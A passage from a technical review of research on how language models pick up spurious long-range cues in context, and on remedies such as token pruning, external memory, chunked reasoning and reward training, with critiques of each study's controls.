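Suppose a model considers eight words equally likely, and a retrieved passage then leads it to give a wrong word a probability of 0.90. If the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy falls from 3 bits to 0.75. The passage passes the check because it reduces entropy by 75%, yet the probability of the true word has dropped from 0.125 to 0.014. Hu and colleagues found a similar effect in real text, where longer contexts lowered a model's average entropy even on tokens it predicted wrongly. Training on the combined text may correct the mistake,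 because the true word still follows, but the check has not confirmed a useful link.

Checking the probability of the true token would fix this problem, but the model that needs the training would still be doing the checking. Any false link it has already learned can therefore count as evidence for a passage that contains the cue. On the training worksheets, for example, the line "Sheet B, x = 7" lowers the header model's entropy from 4.3 bits to 0.9 and also makes the true answer more likely, so it would pass a check based on either measure.

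The search query includes the uncertain word and the 16 words after it, none of which the model has when it makes the prediction. The search may therefore find a passage that resembles the continuation closely enough for the model to copy from it. Golowich and colleagues had a similar problem when they used the true next word to choose the five most helpful distant tokens.

In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the model is uncertain at the word "criticism" in a document about "Neurath's criticism of Descartes' views on science". The search finds a passage where the philosopher Otto Neurath disputes the existence of universal truths and rejects Descartes' idea of rationality. When this passage is placed before the document, the model predicts "criticism" confidently. The lower entropy does not show that the model used the passage's argument, though the link seems reasonable. To test this,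 a researcher could rewrite the passage so that Neurath praises Descartes. If the model still predicted "criticism", it would be responding to the two names or the general topic.

EntropyLong is therefore better evidence about missing dependencies than about false ones. It gives a model more practice at using distant text, and the RULER scores suggest this works, but they don't show whether the model also learned to ignore misleading text. Adding edited passages to the check and repeating it on text from a different source would test that more directly.

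### LeaF: comparing a small model with a large one

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, try to identify harmful words by comparing two models. Their method, LeaF, is a form of distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B for two small Llama models and Qwen2.5-72B for a small Qwen mathematics model.

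LeaF uses problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong. For each token, it calculates a gradient, which measures how strongly each model's loss responds to a small change in the token's internal vector. It scales each model's gradients from 0 to 1 and subtracts the student's value from the teacher's. If the token "Tuesday" scores 0.1 for the teacher and 0.8 for the student, the difference is −0.7. LeaF marks the tokens with the most negative differences, since the student is much more sensitive to them than the teacher is. It treats them as "confounding tokens" only if both models answer correctly without them.

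The program then makes shortened copies of the problem, each without one continuous span of marked tokens. The student trains on the original and on the shortened copies, with this loss:

L = λ KL(teacher, student | full problem) + (1 − λ) KL(teacher, student | shortened problem)

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the teacher's and student's probabilities, and λ sets the balance between the two versions. As with token masking in the path-star task, training sometimes removes an easy cue. A fuller variant of LeaF also removes spans from the earlier part of a written solution while the student learns to continue it.

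The 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 50.0% with ordinary distillation to 54.4% when LeaF removed one marked span at a time, but was 49.2% when LeaF removed all marked tokens together. Guo and colleagues suspect that removing them all at once makes the problems incoherent.

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, in percent.

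| Student | Before distillation | Ordinary distillation | LeaF, problem only | LeaF, problem and solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 24.96 | 33.03 | 34.40 | 34.71 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.29 | 50.29 | 51.88 | 53.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 42.85 | 60.38 | 62.03 | 62.54 |

LeaF improved on ordinary distillation by 1.4 to 2.9 points. In a control experiment, the researchers removed the same number of tokens at random, which made the student slightly better than ordinary distillation on one set of problems and worse on the other two. The benefit therefore depends on which tokens are removed and does not come just from training on incomplete problems. A stricter control would keep a random removal only if both models answered correctly after it, as LeaF does with its own removals.

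LeaF will also fail to mark a false cue that the teacher and student both rely on, because their gradients will be similar. Both are likely to rely on a false cue that comes from a regularity in the corpus, since large models train on much the same web text as small ones. LeaF should work better on mistakes that a small model makes because it is small. Guo and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and programming problems and left long texts to future work, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of distance.

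### How much of the gain from pruning is built in?

Before training anything, Guo and colleagues removed the marked tokens and asked the student again. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by more than 20%. They present this as evidence that distracting words cause many reasoning errors.

Part of this gain comes from testing only problems that the student had got wrong, so its accuracy started at zero and could not fall. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems and fails 700 on its first attempt. If it tries those 700 again, it should solve about 210, so its accuracy on them would rise from zero to 30% without any real improvement. In the test, the student always chose its most probable next token, so repeating the same prompt would have produced the same wrong answer. But deleting almost any words can change that answer, and some of the changed answers will be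 right.

LeaF's later rule accepts a token only if removing it corrects the answer. Applying that rule in this test would have exaggerated the gain much further, because accuracy on the selected problems would have been 100% by definition. The much smaller gain suggests that the test used only the gradient comparison. It still needed one control that deleted random spans of the same length from the same failed problems, and another that deleted the marked spans from problems the student had solved and counted the new errors.

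Jiang and colleagues came closer to a full count because they included problems that the model had originally solved. On the school mathematics problems, suppressing a word changed the final answer in 23% of the cases where they intervened, and corrections outnumbered new errors by 8.9 percentage points. This is a net improvement, but some of the changes made a correct answer wrong or replaced one wrong answer with another.

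*Less Noise, More Voice* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to LeaF, introduces LENS, a method that marks the prompt tokens whose predicted probability has changed most since the start of reinforcement learning. The paper again reports gains of over 20% on problems that models had previously failed, but removing the marked tokens helped with only about 20% of prompts. A large change in a token's probability does not show that the token affects the answer, so LENS uses the prompt without the marked tokens only when it gives more correct answers. It then trains the model to produce those answers from the original prompt. On mathematics, the final models scored 3.88% higher on average than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

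### Removing irrelevant text when the model answers

An older approach edits the model's input without changing the model. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, prompted Llama-2-70B-chat to rewrite each prompt without the irrelevant parts. The model then answered using only the rewritten version.

Next-token training can encourage models to repeat names from the context. Once a text has mentioned a name, that name is likely to appear again, so a model can lower its loss by making every name in the context more probable. In one experiment, researchers asked three models where Sam Liccardo, then the mayor of San José, was born. The models answered Sunnyvale when the question came after a few sentences about that city, and Saratoga when the sentences were about Saratoga instead. This is one of the clearest interventions on a plausible spurious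 dependency, because the researchers changed only an irrelevant name and the answer changed to match. However, the name was only a few sentences from the question, so the experiment didn't test a long-range dependency.

On factual questions to which the researchers had added a user's opinion about the answer, rewriting the prompt raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% that the model scored without any opinion. On mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence about the same topic, it raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. However, the model that decides what is irrelevant is the same one that the irrelevant text misleads, so it may delete something necessary, which it cannot then recover. Weston and Sukhbaatar tested a version that kept the original prompt beside the rewritten one, but this also keeps the misleading text.

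Later methods make smaller changes or move the correction into training. Jiang and colleagues suppress a single word inside the model and keep the rest of the prompt. LeaF and LENS use shortened prompts only during training, so the finished model can work with the original text. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples that began with irrelevant text, which largely stopped such text from shortening its reasoning. Training could in principle remove the dependency itself, whereas rewriting or suppression must be repeated for every new prompt.

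### Editing the correlation in the training data

The most direct way to test where a dependency comes from is to change the training data and train again. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes such an experiment with OLMo-3-7B. In the data for a late stage of the model's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic step-by-step reasoning examples begin with "Okay". Starting the model's answer with "Okay" makes it more likely to reason, although the word contains no information about the problem.

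The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in this data and repeated the late stage with 10 billion tokens. "Chicken" then triggered reasoning, though the model could still use the word normally in other contexts. This is strong evidence that a correlation in the training data can turn an arbitrary word into a cue to reason.

Removing the old cue, "Okay", was harder. Deleting it from the late training stage cut the probability that the model would begin an answer with it from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But the model still reasoned when the researchers wrote the word for it. The cue had already improved accuracy before the late stage, so the deletion did not erase what the model had learned earlier. To redirect the word's effect, the researchers had to give it a new use by pairing it with questions.

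This cue comes right before the reasoning, so the experiment does not test a long-range dependency. For a distant cue, such as the letter on the worksheets, researchers would probably have to remove the link from every training stage that contains it, or add enough worksheets on which the letter gives the wrong answer.

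## Would a short working context with an external memory prevent the problem?

Removing false links one at a time requires finding them first. Han and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which is to have the model reason over only a few tokens at a time and keep everything else in a separate memory. A distant token can't distort a prediction if it isn't in the context. They did not build this, but several later systems resemble parts of it.

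### A small reasoner and a large memory

The reasoning network learns when to read from and write to the external memory. Older designs such as the Neural Turing Machine learned this by passing gradients back through every memory access, which often made training unstable. Han and colleagues would instead treat each read or write as a separate choice and reward the choices that lead to good answers. They would start with tasks that need few reads and writes, then move on to longer tasks.

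Their appendix gives pseudocode, which works roughly as follows:

1. Start the task with an empty context.
2. Add the next piece of the task to the context.
3. Choose an action. A read copies an item from memory into the context, and a write stores an item in memory under a name.
4. Reason over the context and produce an output.
5. Calculate a reward from the output and the cost of using the memory.

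Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the task is finished, and the model learns from the rewards. In the worksheet example, the top line is "Sheet B, x = 7" and the last problem, several hundred tokens later, is "x + 5 =". When the model reaches the top line, it writes "x = 7" to memory. By the last problem, the top line has dropped out of the small window. The model reads x from memory, so its context contains "x + 5 =" and "x = 7" but not the letter B, and it has to add to get the answer.

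However, the model could still store the letter instead of x. Every B sheet on the training site ends in 12, so storing "B" would earn the same reward on those sheets. A penalty for using memory may favor x, because x is enough to solve every sheet and the letter is enough for only some. But this applies only to a model that can already add, so a false clue that earns a reward can still end up in the memory.

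The pseudocode also leaves out the small window. It adds text to the context at every step and never removes any, so "Sheet B" would still be there at the last problem. A working version would need a rule for what to remove.

The design resembles retrieval-augmented generation, a common method in which a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. That search usually follows a fixed rule, such as picking the passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's, and the model then has to reason over a long prompt. In Han and colleagues' design, the model learns what to look up and can search repeatedly. On a hard mathematics problem, it might look up a theorem, store an intermediate result, and then search for a second theorem that applies to that result. Han and colleagues also expect that developers could prepare the model for a new subject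 by adding texts to the memory.

### Why local steps might be enough

A small window makes sense only if a model can connect facts that are far apart by combining facts that appear close together. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) shows when this works. In its example, a model trained on Wikipedia has to describe the climate of France's capital. The page about France names Paris and the page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages connect France directly to an oceanic climate. The model does better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

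Suppose A, B and C can each be 0 or 1. A influences B, and B influences C. Some training texts show A with B and others show B with C, but none shows A with C. When A is 1, B is 1 with probability 0.9. C is 1 with probability 0.8 when B is 1, and 0.2 when B is 0. The true probability that C is 1 when A is 1 is then

P(C | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The theorem of Prystawski and colleagues assumes that training fits the data but also pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities. For A and C, which never appear together, only the pull remains, so the model's direct prediction is 0.5. For pairs that do appear together, its estimates lie between the truth and 0.5. If the truth gets 80% of the weight, the model estimates 0.82 instead of 0.9, 0.74 instead of 0.8, and 0.26 instead of 0.2. Reasoning through B then gives

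0.82 × 0.74 + 0.18 × 0.26 = 0.65

The error is 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the direct prediction. The advantage depends on a strong relation between A and C. If the true probability were 0.5, the direct prediction would already be right.

Prystawski and colleagues then trained small transformers on data from ten artificial networks, each with 100 variables. Most training samples showed only a small neighbourhood of variables that influenced one another, and certain pairs never appeared together. The models predicted those pairs much better when they first generated values for intermediate variables, even when they had to choose the variables themselves. Generating irrelevant variables did not help. Models that trained on local samples and used intermediate steps came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw all the variables together needed more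 than three times as much training to predict as well without intermediate steps.

"Local" here means close in the network of influences, not close on the page. In a control condition, the researchers chose the neighbourhoods from an unrelated network. The samples were still small, but their variables were only weakly related, and the models could not learn useful steps to chain together. So a short context helps only if it contains related information. Cutting a novel into 512-token pieces would separate the mention of the heroine's brother from the later passage that requires his name.

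The experiment gives some evidence that extra context can hinder learning. On pairs that appeared together in training, the average squared error of direct predictions was 0.013 with complete samples and 0.003 to 0.004 with local ones. But Prystawski and colleagues did not test whether the models trained on complete samples had learned accidental links or just learned more slowly.

### Familiar steps in unfamiliar solutions

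In *The Signal Is in the Steps*, Just, Ko and Jia (2025) looked for similar locality in written solutions to mathematics problems. They converted test solutions, both whole and step by step, into numerical representations and measured how similar each was to its nearest neighbour in the training data. Similarity averaged 0.935 for single steps and 0.760 for whole solutions, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction. They conclude that models solve new problems by recombining familiar steps.

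Part of that gap may come from how the comparison was made. The training set had 817 problems, and solutions typically had 100 to 300 steps, so each test step had perhaps a hundred times as many possible matches as a whole solution. Short steps are also more likely to match by chance. A better test would compare single steps with random passages of the same length.

Just and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem above. The weight that a model gives to the true probability in a particular context is

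λ = p / (p + βu)

Here p is how often the context occurs in training, and βu is the strength of the pull towards equal probabilities. If p is four times βu, then λ is 0.8, as in the example with A, B and C. If the context never occurs, λ is zero. They note that real reasoning may contain genuine long-range dependencies, which the theorem leaves out. They also note that a model in an unfamiliar context may repeat earlier text instead of spreading its probability evenly.

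When a model read the false statement "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", it gave the first "3" a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%. A model with a long context can therefore give a wrong answer a high probability simply because that answer appeared earlier.

Just and colleagues used this finding to select training data. For each problem, they picked one correct solution from those written by three other models. Their local scoring method based the choice on the probability that the model to be trained assigned to each step, given only the problem and a few preceding steps. They compared this with full-context scoring, which used the probability of every token given all the earlier text. After training on the chosen solutions, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 72.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks with local scoring, 63.2% with full-context scoring and 65.1% with random choices. Although all the training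 problems were mathematical, local scoring also beat full-context scoring by 9.1 percentage points on difficult science questions and 2.9 on hard programming problems.

This is evidence of transfer to other subjects, but the short window was used only to choose the data, and the model then trained on complete solutions.

### Reasoning in chunks

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the small window that Han and colleagues describe. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a procedure called Delethink. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens, and the program then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens. The model continues from there. After four resets, it has written up to 24,000 tokens but never had more than about 8,000 in its context. The reward depends only on whether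 the final answer is correct, so the model has to learn to put the information it will need in the tokens the program keeps.

On competition mathematics, the model did at least as well as one trained to reason in a single 24,000-token context. Aghajohari and colleagues also tested it on science questions and programming, which they count as out-of-distribution because the training used only mathematics. On these tasks it matched or slightly beat the long-context model, so the short context did not harm transfer or clearly improve it.

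The difference was larger when the models could write for longer than in training. The long-context model stopped improving near its training limit, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. Even before the new training, the original model sometimes did better on competition problems with resets than without them. The researchers suggest that a model without information about the resets is less likely to stop because it appears to have more room left. This fits Rodionov and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text before a problem shortens reasoning. In both cases, a fuller context may lead a model to finish too early, even without a false link between particular words.

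Delethink is mainly meant to save computation. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with solutions of roughly 95,000 tokens would take 27 months on a single Nvidia H100 chip with ordinary reasoning and 7 months with Delethink. *InftyThink+* (2026) likewise describes Delethink as a response to the growing computation and memory that long reasoning requires. That paper presents a reinforcement learning version of InftyThink, an earlier method in which the model summarises its reasoning and continues from the summary.

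### Reading long documents with a small memory

Neither Delethink nor MemAgent has a store from which to recover deleted text, but MemAgent's model learns more explicitly what to keep. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a question and a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model replaces its memory with a new version of at most 1,024 tokens. Each step fits in a window of about 8,000 tokens. At the end, the model answers from the question and the memory alone, and training rewards correct answers.

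The table compares the 14-billion-parameter version with a model of the same size that has a one-million-token window. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Document length in tokens | MemAgent | Long-window model |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5 | 60.2 |
| 112,000 | 81.3 | 50.0 |
| 448,000 | 79.7 | 8.6 |
| 896,000 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| 3,500,000 | 71.1 | Not tested |

At 3.5 million tokens, the model has rewritten its memory about 700 times. Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure lost much more accuracy on long documents. In another test, Yu and colleagues moved the relevant passages to different parts of the document, including the middle, and found no position where the model did consistently worse. The procedure therefore seems to avoid the "lost in the middle" effect on this task.

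But these questions came from the same kind of synthetic data as the first stage of training, so the table measures transfer to longer documents rather than to new reasoning. The long-window model did not receive this training, which may explain much of why it did worse on short documents. MemAgent also improved on other question-answering datasets and on summaries of government reports and meetings, so the memory skill is useful for other reading tasks, but none of the tests required an unfamiliar method of reasoning.

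The model also knows the question before it starts reading, which makes it much easier to decide what to keep. Han and colleagues want a general memory that can help answer questions that haven't been asked yet, so the system would have to keep the original text or guess what might matter later.

### Lookup memory inside a model

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, separated some of a model's stored knowledge from its computation. Their module, Engram, looks up the last two or three tokens in a large table of learned vectors. For a phrase such as "Princess of Wales", the model can retrieve part of the meaning directly instead of working it out over several layers. A gate then reduces the effect of any retrieved vector that doesn't fit the context.

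The experiment compared two 27-billion-parameter models, one with Engram and one without, trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same amount of computation per token. Engram raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4% on a broad test of knowledge, from 50.9% to 55.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 28.3% to 30.7% on competition mathematics. Internal signals at the fifth layer of the Engram model were most similar to those at about the twelfth layer of the other model, which suggests that Engram's lookup left more layers for other work.

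These results support the idea that a separate store of knowledge can help reasoning, but they do not support a short window. Cheng and colleagues argue that Engram handles local phrases and so frees attention for distant text. After both models had further training with a 32,000-token window, the Engram model scored 89.0% on tracking variables through long texts, compared with 77.0% for the other model. The gains in reasoning were measured on standard benchmarks, which do not isolate out-of-distribution reasoning. The model also cannot write new facts to Engram's table while solving a problem, as it can with the memory in Han and colleagues' design.

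Delethink and MemAgent start from models already trained on ordinary next-token prediction, so they cannot show whether a small window would have stopped those models from learning false links. Cabannes and colleagues trained hybrid models with short attention windows from the start, but their tests measured recall from long texts. SkyLadder also starts with a short window but then widens it. A proper test would require training a reasoner from scratch with a small window and a memory, training a long-window model on the same data, and comparing the two on unfamiliar problems.

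### When the missing text matters

A small window removes genuine dependencies along with spurious ones. If the memory doesn't return the page that names the heroine's brother, the model can't work out "Tobias". This failure is more likely when a problem needs several lookups. If each lookup succeeds 95% of the time, five lookups all succeed only 77% of the time. The window can also drop an instruction. If a programmer asks for code that counts from 1, the model may go back to counting from 0 once the request has left the window. Delethink avoids this by always keeping the question.

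Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task that would defeat their method and chose crosswords, where a solver must remember the words already filled in. They tested gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model, neither trained with resets. Resets made little difference on 7-by-7 grids, but both models did worse with them on 14-by-14 grids. In the mathematics training, a 4,000-token window did slightly worse than an 8,000-token one, and a 2,000-token window did clearly worse than either, although it still improved on the original model.

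A model that checks only nearby steps can also miss an early mistake. Just and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their local scores: a step that follows correctly from a wrong result still scores well. If the memory stores only the wrong result and not the working behind it, the model may have no way to find the error later.

### Training with a window that cuts solutions off

Short windows can cause a further problem during reinforcement learning if the model must finish its answer within them. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 4,000-token window to train a small mathematical reasoning model that had previously trained with windows of up to 24,000 tokens. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, yet solutions soon became much shorter. As training continued, accuracy fluctuated more and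 gradually declined.

The likely cause is that the window cut off good solutions before they reached an answer. Wang and colleagues cut off the original model's solutions, which ran up to 8,000 tokens, at 4,000. About 29% of the correct ones then failed the automatic check, and most of these had lost only the final answer or the last few steps.

The training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of eight attempts get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 and scaling the result gives every token in a successful attempt a signal of about +1 and every token in a failed one about −1. If one of the failures is a correct solution that ran out of space before finishing, training discourages all of its steps, including the good ones.

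The table shows results from the checkpoint the researchers chose for its balance of accuracy and length. Their remedy is step-level advantage selection. In each failed attempt, it removes the penalty from the 30% of steps the model was most confident about, and in each successful attempt, it removes the reward from the 30% the model was least confident about.

| Model | Mathematics average (%) | Science questions (%) | Tokens per science answer |
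|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 52.4 | 35.7 | 4,860 |
| 4,000-token window | 53.6 | 32.5 | 1,515 |
| 4,000-token window with the remedy | 54.5 | 37.2 | 2,998 |

The short window slightly improved performance on mathematics, the subject of the training, but lowered it on science questions outside that subject. Han and colleagues hope a small window will have the opposite effect. However, the remedy used the same window and did better on both, so the drop in science performance probably occurred because training penalised unfinished solutions. Delethink avoids much of this problem because a model that reaches the end of its window can continue in a new one.

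## Would training by reward prevent the problem?

Han and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is to replace next-token pretraining with training by reward. They call ordinary text "passive data" because it usually gives results without the reasoning behind them, as in "3×4=12". A model rewarded for correct answers could produce its own working, such as "3×4=4+(4+4)=12", and they expect this to teach multiplication better. They also point to o1, which had extensive training by reward and did best in Brainfuck.

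### What reward changes

In the path-star task, a model trained by reward must write the whole route itself, without the correct earlier nodes that teacher forcing supplies. With ten arms, a model that guesses an arm and follows it to the end earns the reward 10% of the time.

The training signal may be less different than this suggests. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, build on a form of reinforcement learning called MaxRL, which gives a correct output a reward of 1 and any other output 0. Its update is

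∇ log p(x) = average of ∇ log P(y | x) over the model's correct outputs y

Here p(x) is the probability that the model solves problem x, and ∇ is the gradient. Each update is therefore next-token training on the model's own correct outputs. In the path-star example, the only correct output is 7, 5, 1, 8. If the model writes nothing else, training by reward gives the same average update as teacher forcing, including the easy lookups for 1 and 8.

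Training by reward differs from next-token training when the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. It might first write 8, 1, 5, tracing the arm back from the goal, and then give the route. Reward reinforces this reasoning even if no training text contains it, but the model must first produce it by chance, because a problem it never solves contributes nothing to the update.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped a transformer compute the parity of 50 bits. When long demonstrations were scarce, the transformer failed on new strings after next-token training alone, but succeeded after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The new strings also had 50 bits, so this was not an out-of-distribution test.

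Training by reward does not rule out a shortcut that reaches the right answer, such as inferring it from the letter in a worksheet's header. Having the model write out its reasoning doesn't solve this, because "this is a B sheet, so the answer is 12" also earns the reward. Reward would penalise the shortcut only on B sheets with other answers, where next-token training would penalise it too.

### Learning Go with and without human games

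Han and colleagues argue that next-token pretraining leaves a model in a "local minimum" of reasoning that later reinforcement learning cannot easily escape. Their precedent is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself and surpassed AlphaGo, a program that had first learned from human games. The two programs differed in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board.

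One agent learned only from self-play. The other first learned to predict the moves in about 81,000 human games and then trained by self-play to maximise

reward − β × KL(current agent, agent after pretraining)

The second term penalises the agent for moving away from its starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers often use such a penalty with language models.

The self-play agent won every game against an agent trained only on human games. Against the pretrained agent, it won 66% of games when the tie was weak (β = 0.1) and 92% when it was strong (β = 0.5). The strength of the tie therefore greatly affected the result, but the experiment did not include a pretrained agent without one. Han and colleagues concede that the two kinds of agent could converge on the same strategy if there were no tie and training were unlimited.

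They argue that language models generally need the penalty because without it they can drift into gibberish that still earns a high reward. But the penalty isn't always necessary. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reward, and it averaged 42.2% without the penalty and about 41.4% with a weak one.

The Go experiment provides little evidence about long-range dependencies. The current board contains almost everything a player needs to choose a move, and the researchers did not vary how much history the agents could use. They also measured playing strength on the board used in training and did not test transfer to unfamiliar problems.

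### Finding orthogonal vectors

Han and colleagues' second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In each question, the model had to choose which of four vectors was orthogonal to a given vector, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. For [−2, −1, 0], the answer was [0, 0, 2]. There were 100 training questions and 100 test questions of the same kind. The table gives accuracy in percent.

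| Training | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 89 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100 | 82 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reward | 100 | 80 |
| Reward only | 94 | 93 |

With 100 test questions, the four-point gain from reward alone could be chance, but the 13-point gap between the last two rows probably isn't. Supervised fine-tuning hurt performance here, and the reward stage didn't reverse that.

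This probably happened because the supervised examples gave answers without reasoning steps. After 100 passes through them, the model had stopped reasoning step by step, so the reward stage had no reasoning to reinforce. That stage was also short, at 31 steps, and used the stronger of the two ties from the Go experiment. A fairer comparison would include supervised examples with written solutions.

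This experiment does not isolate long-range dependencies either, because each question is only a line or two long. It also starts from a model already pretrained on next-token prediction, so it cannot show the effect of training by reward from scratch. Han and colleagues describe it as a cheaper proxy for that test.

### Does next-token training hold back later learning?

Two larger studies are relevant to the "local minimum" claim. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games. They fine-tuned these models on written-out lines of play, then trained them by reward on chess puzzles. Models with a lower next-token loss did better after reward training, and models with more pretraining also improved faster during it. A 1-billion-parameter language model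 trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

If pretraining trapped models, more of it should have made the reward stage less effective. On hard puzzles, reward training also led models to choose correct moves that they had almost never chosen before, although it reinforced some wrong moves too. But every model was first trained on human games, so a model trained only by reward might still have been stronger.

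Shen and colleagues consider that alternative currently impractical for language. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, an untrained model would produce a particular four-token answer about once in 2.6 × 10¹⁸ attempts. Han and colleagues recognise this problem. They suggest, but have not tested, starting with synthetic games that use few tokens, then keeping the model's middle layers and adapting its input and output layers to language.

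*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much next-token training a model needs before training by reward can improve it. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and trained those copies by reward on mathematics problems. After only 4 billion tokens, training by reward raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. However, some runs on copies saved before 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and these figures exclude the failed runs.

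The study also repeats Han and colleagues' second comparison on a larger scale. From 10 billion tokens on, training by reward alone matched supervised fine-tuning followed by reward when each training problem came with one written solution. When each came with about 23 solutions, the combination gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. On harder competition problems, reward alone did worse than supervised fine-tuning until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the pretraining data.

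So a supervised stage need not hurt accuracy, but it may narrow the range of solutions a model produces. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 32 attempts was correct. Training by reward alone raised this figure, whereas training by reward after supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered it. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while training by reward left them nearly unchanged. The unchanged scores suggest that the reward-trained model kept its earlier abilities, but they don't show that its mathematical reasoning transferred to other subjects.

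### When the training data contain shortcuts

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training by reward protects a model from shortcuts. They used questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. A first-order question is about what Anna thinks, and a second-order question is about what Anna thinks Ben thinks.

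The researchers first checked eight datasets for shortcuts. They had a language model propose simple rules from sample questions, then turned the rules into code and tested them on other questions. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as option length, predicted the answer.

Four datasets had serious shortcuts. In one of them, ExploreToM, 58% of the questions are about a room, and choosing the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For the rest, choosing the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together the two rules score 87% without any reasoning about beliefs.

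Zhong and colleagues then trained models on ExploreToM and tested them on another dataset, Hi-ToM. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reward, with written reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reward, answer only | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All three kinds of training raised accuracy on familiar questions and lowered it on the other dataset, Hi-ToM, by eight to ten points. This is good evidence that reward does not by itself prevent a model from learning shortcuts that transfer badly. But Hi-ToM is an imperfect test of reasoning because it also has a shortcut, so a model's score could fall because it applied the wrong shortcut or rise because it found the right one.

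The results differed when Zhong and colleagues trained on datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. The next table compares results for the same model, or its version for images and video, on several tests.

| Test | No training | Supervised | Reward, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM stories, familiar kinds of question | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Second-order questions after training on first-order ones | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
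| Videos with stories moved to five new settings, such as a medieval castle | 47.8 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| OpenToM stories edited to reverse the answer | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |
| ToMATO conversations after training on OpenToM | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |

Reward training did better than supervised training on every test, and its lead was usually larger when the questions differed from those in training. The edited stories come closest to the interventions described earlier, because the researchers changed a few words, such as "like" to "dislike", and knew how the answer should change. Scores on these stories fell 17 points with supervised training and 8 with reward training.

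Written reasoning explains much of this advantage. When the reward-trained model had to answer immediately, it scored 78.7% on OpenToM, below supervised training. The path-star example suggests why, since reward and supervised training push a model in much the same direction when it writes only the one correct answer. As in the vector experiment, the supervised examples contained no reasoning, so the study did not test whether supervised training on good explanations would have done as well. None of the tests varied context length or traced an error to a distant word.

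### Rewarding predictions of ordinary text

Questions with checkable answers are scarce compared with ordinary text, so several groups have tried to get rewards from the text itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason in writing about what comes next and gave it a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the text.

Despite the name, this was an additional stage of training for a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason. It used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on graduate-level questions in 285 fields. These gains suggest some transfer beyond mathematics.

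Hatamizadeh and colleagues reward a thought according to how much it helps the model predict the next token:

reward = log P(xₜ | earlier text, thought) − log P̄(xₜ | earlier text)

P̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which predicts without the thought. The method trains only the thought's tokens and has no ordinary next-token loss, but the researchers applied it to models already pretrained on next-token prediction.

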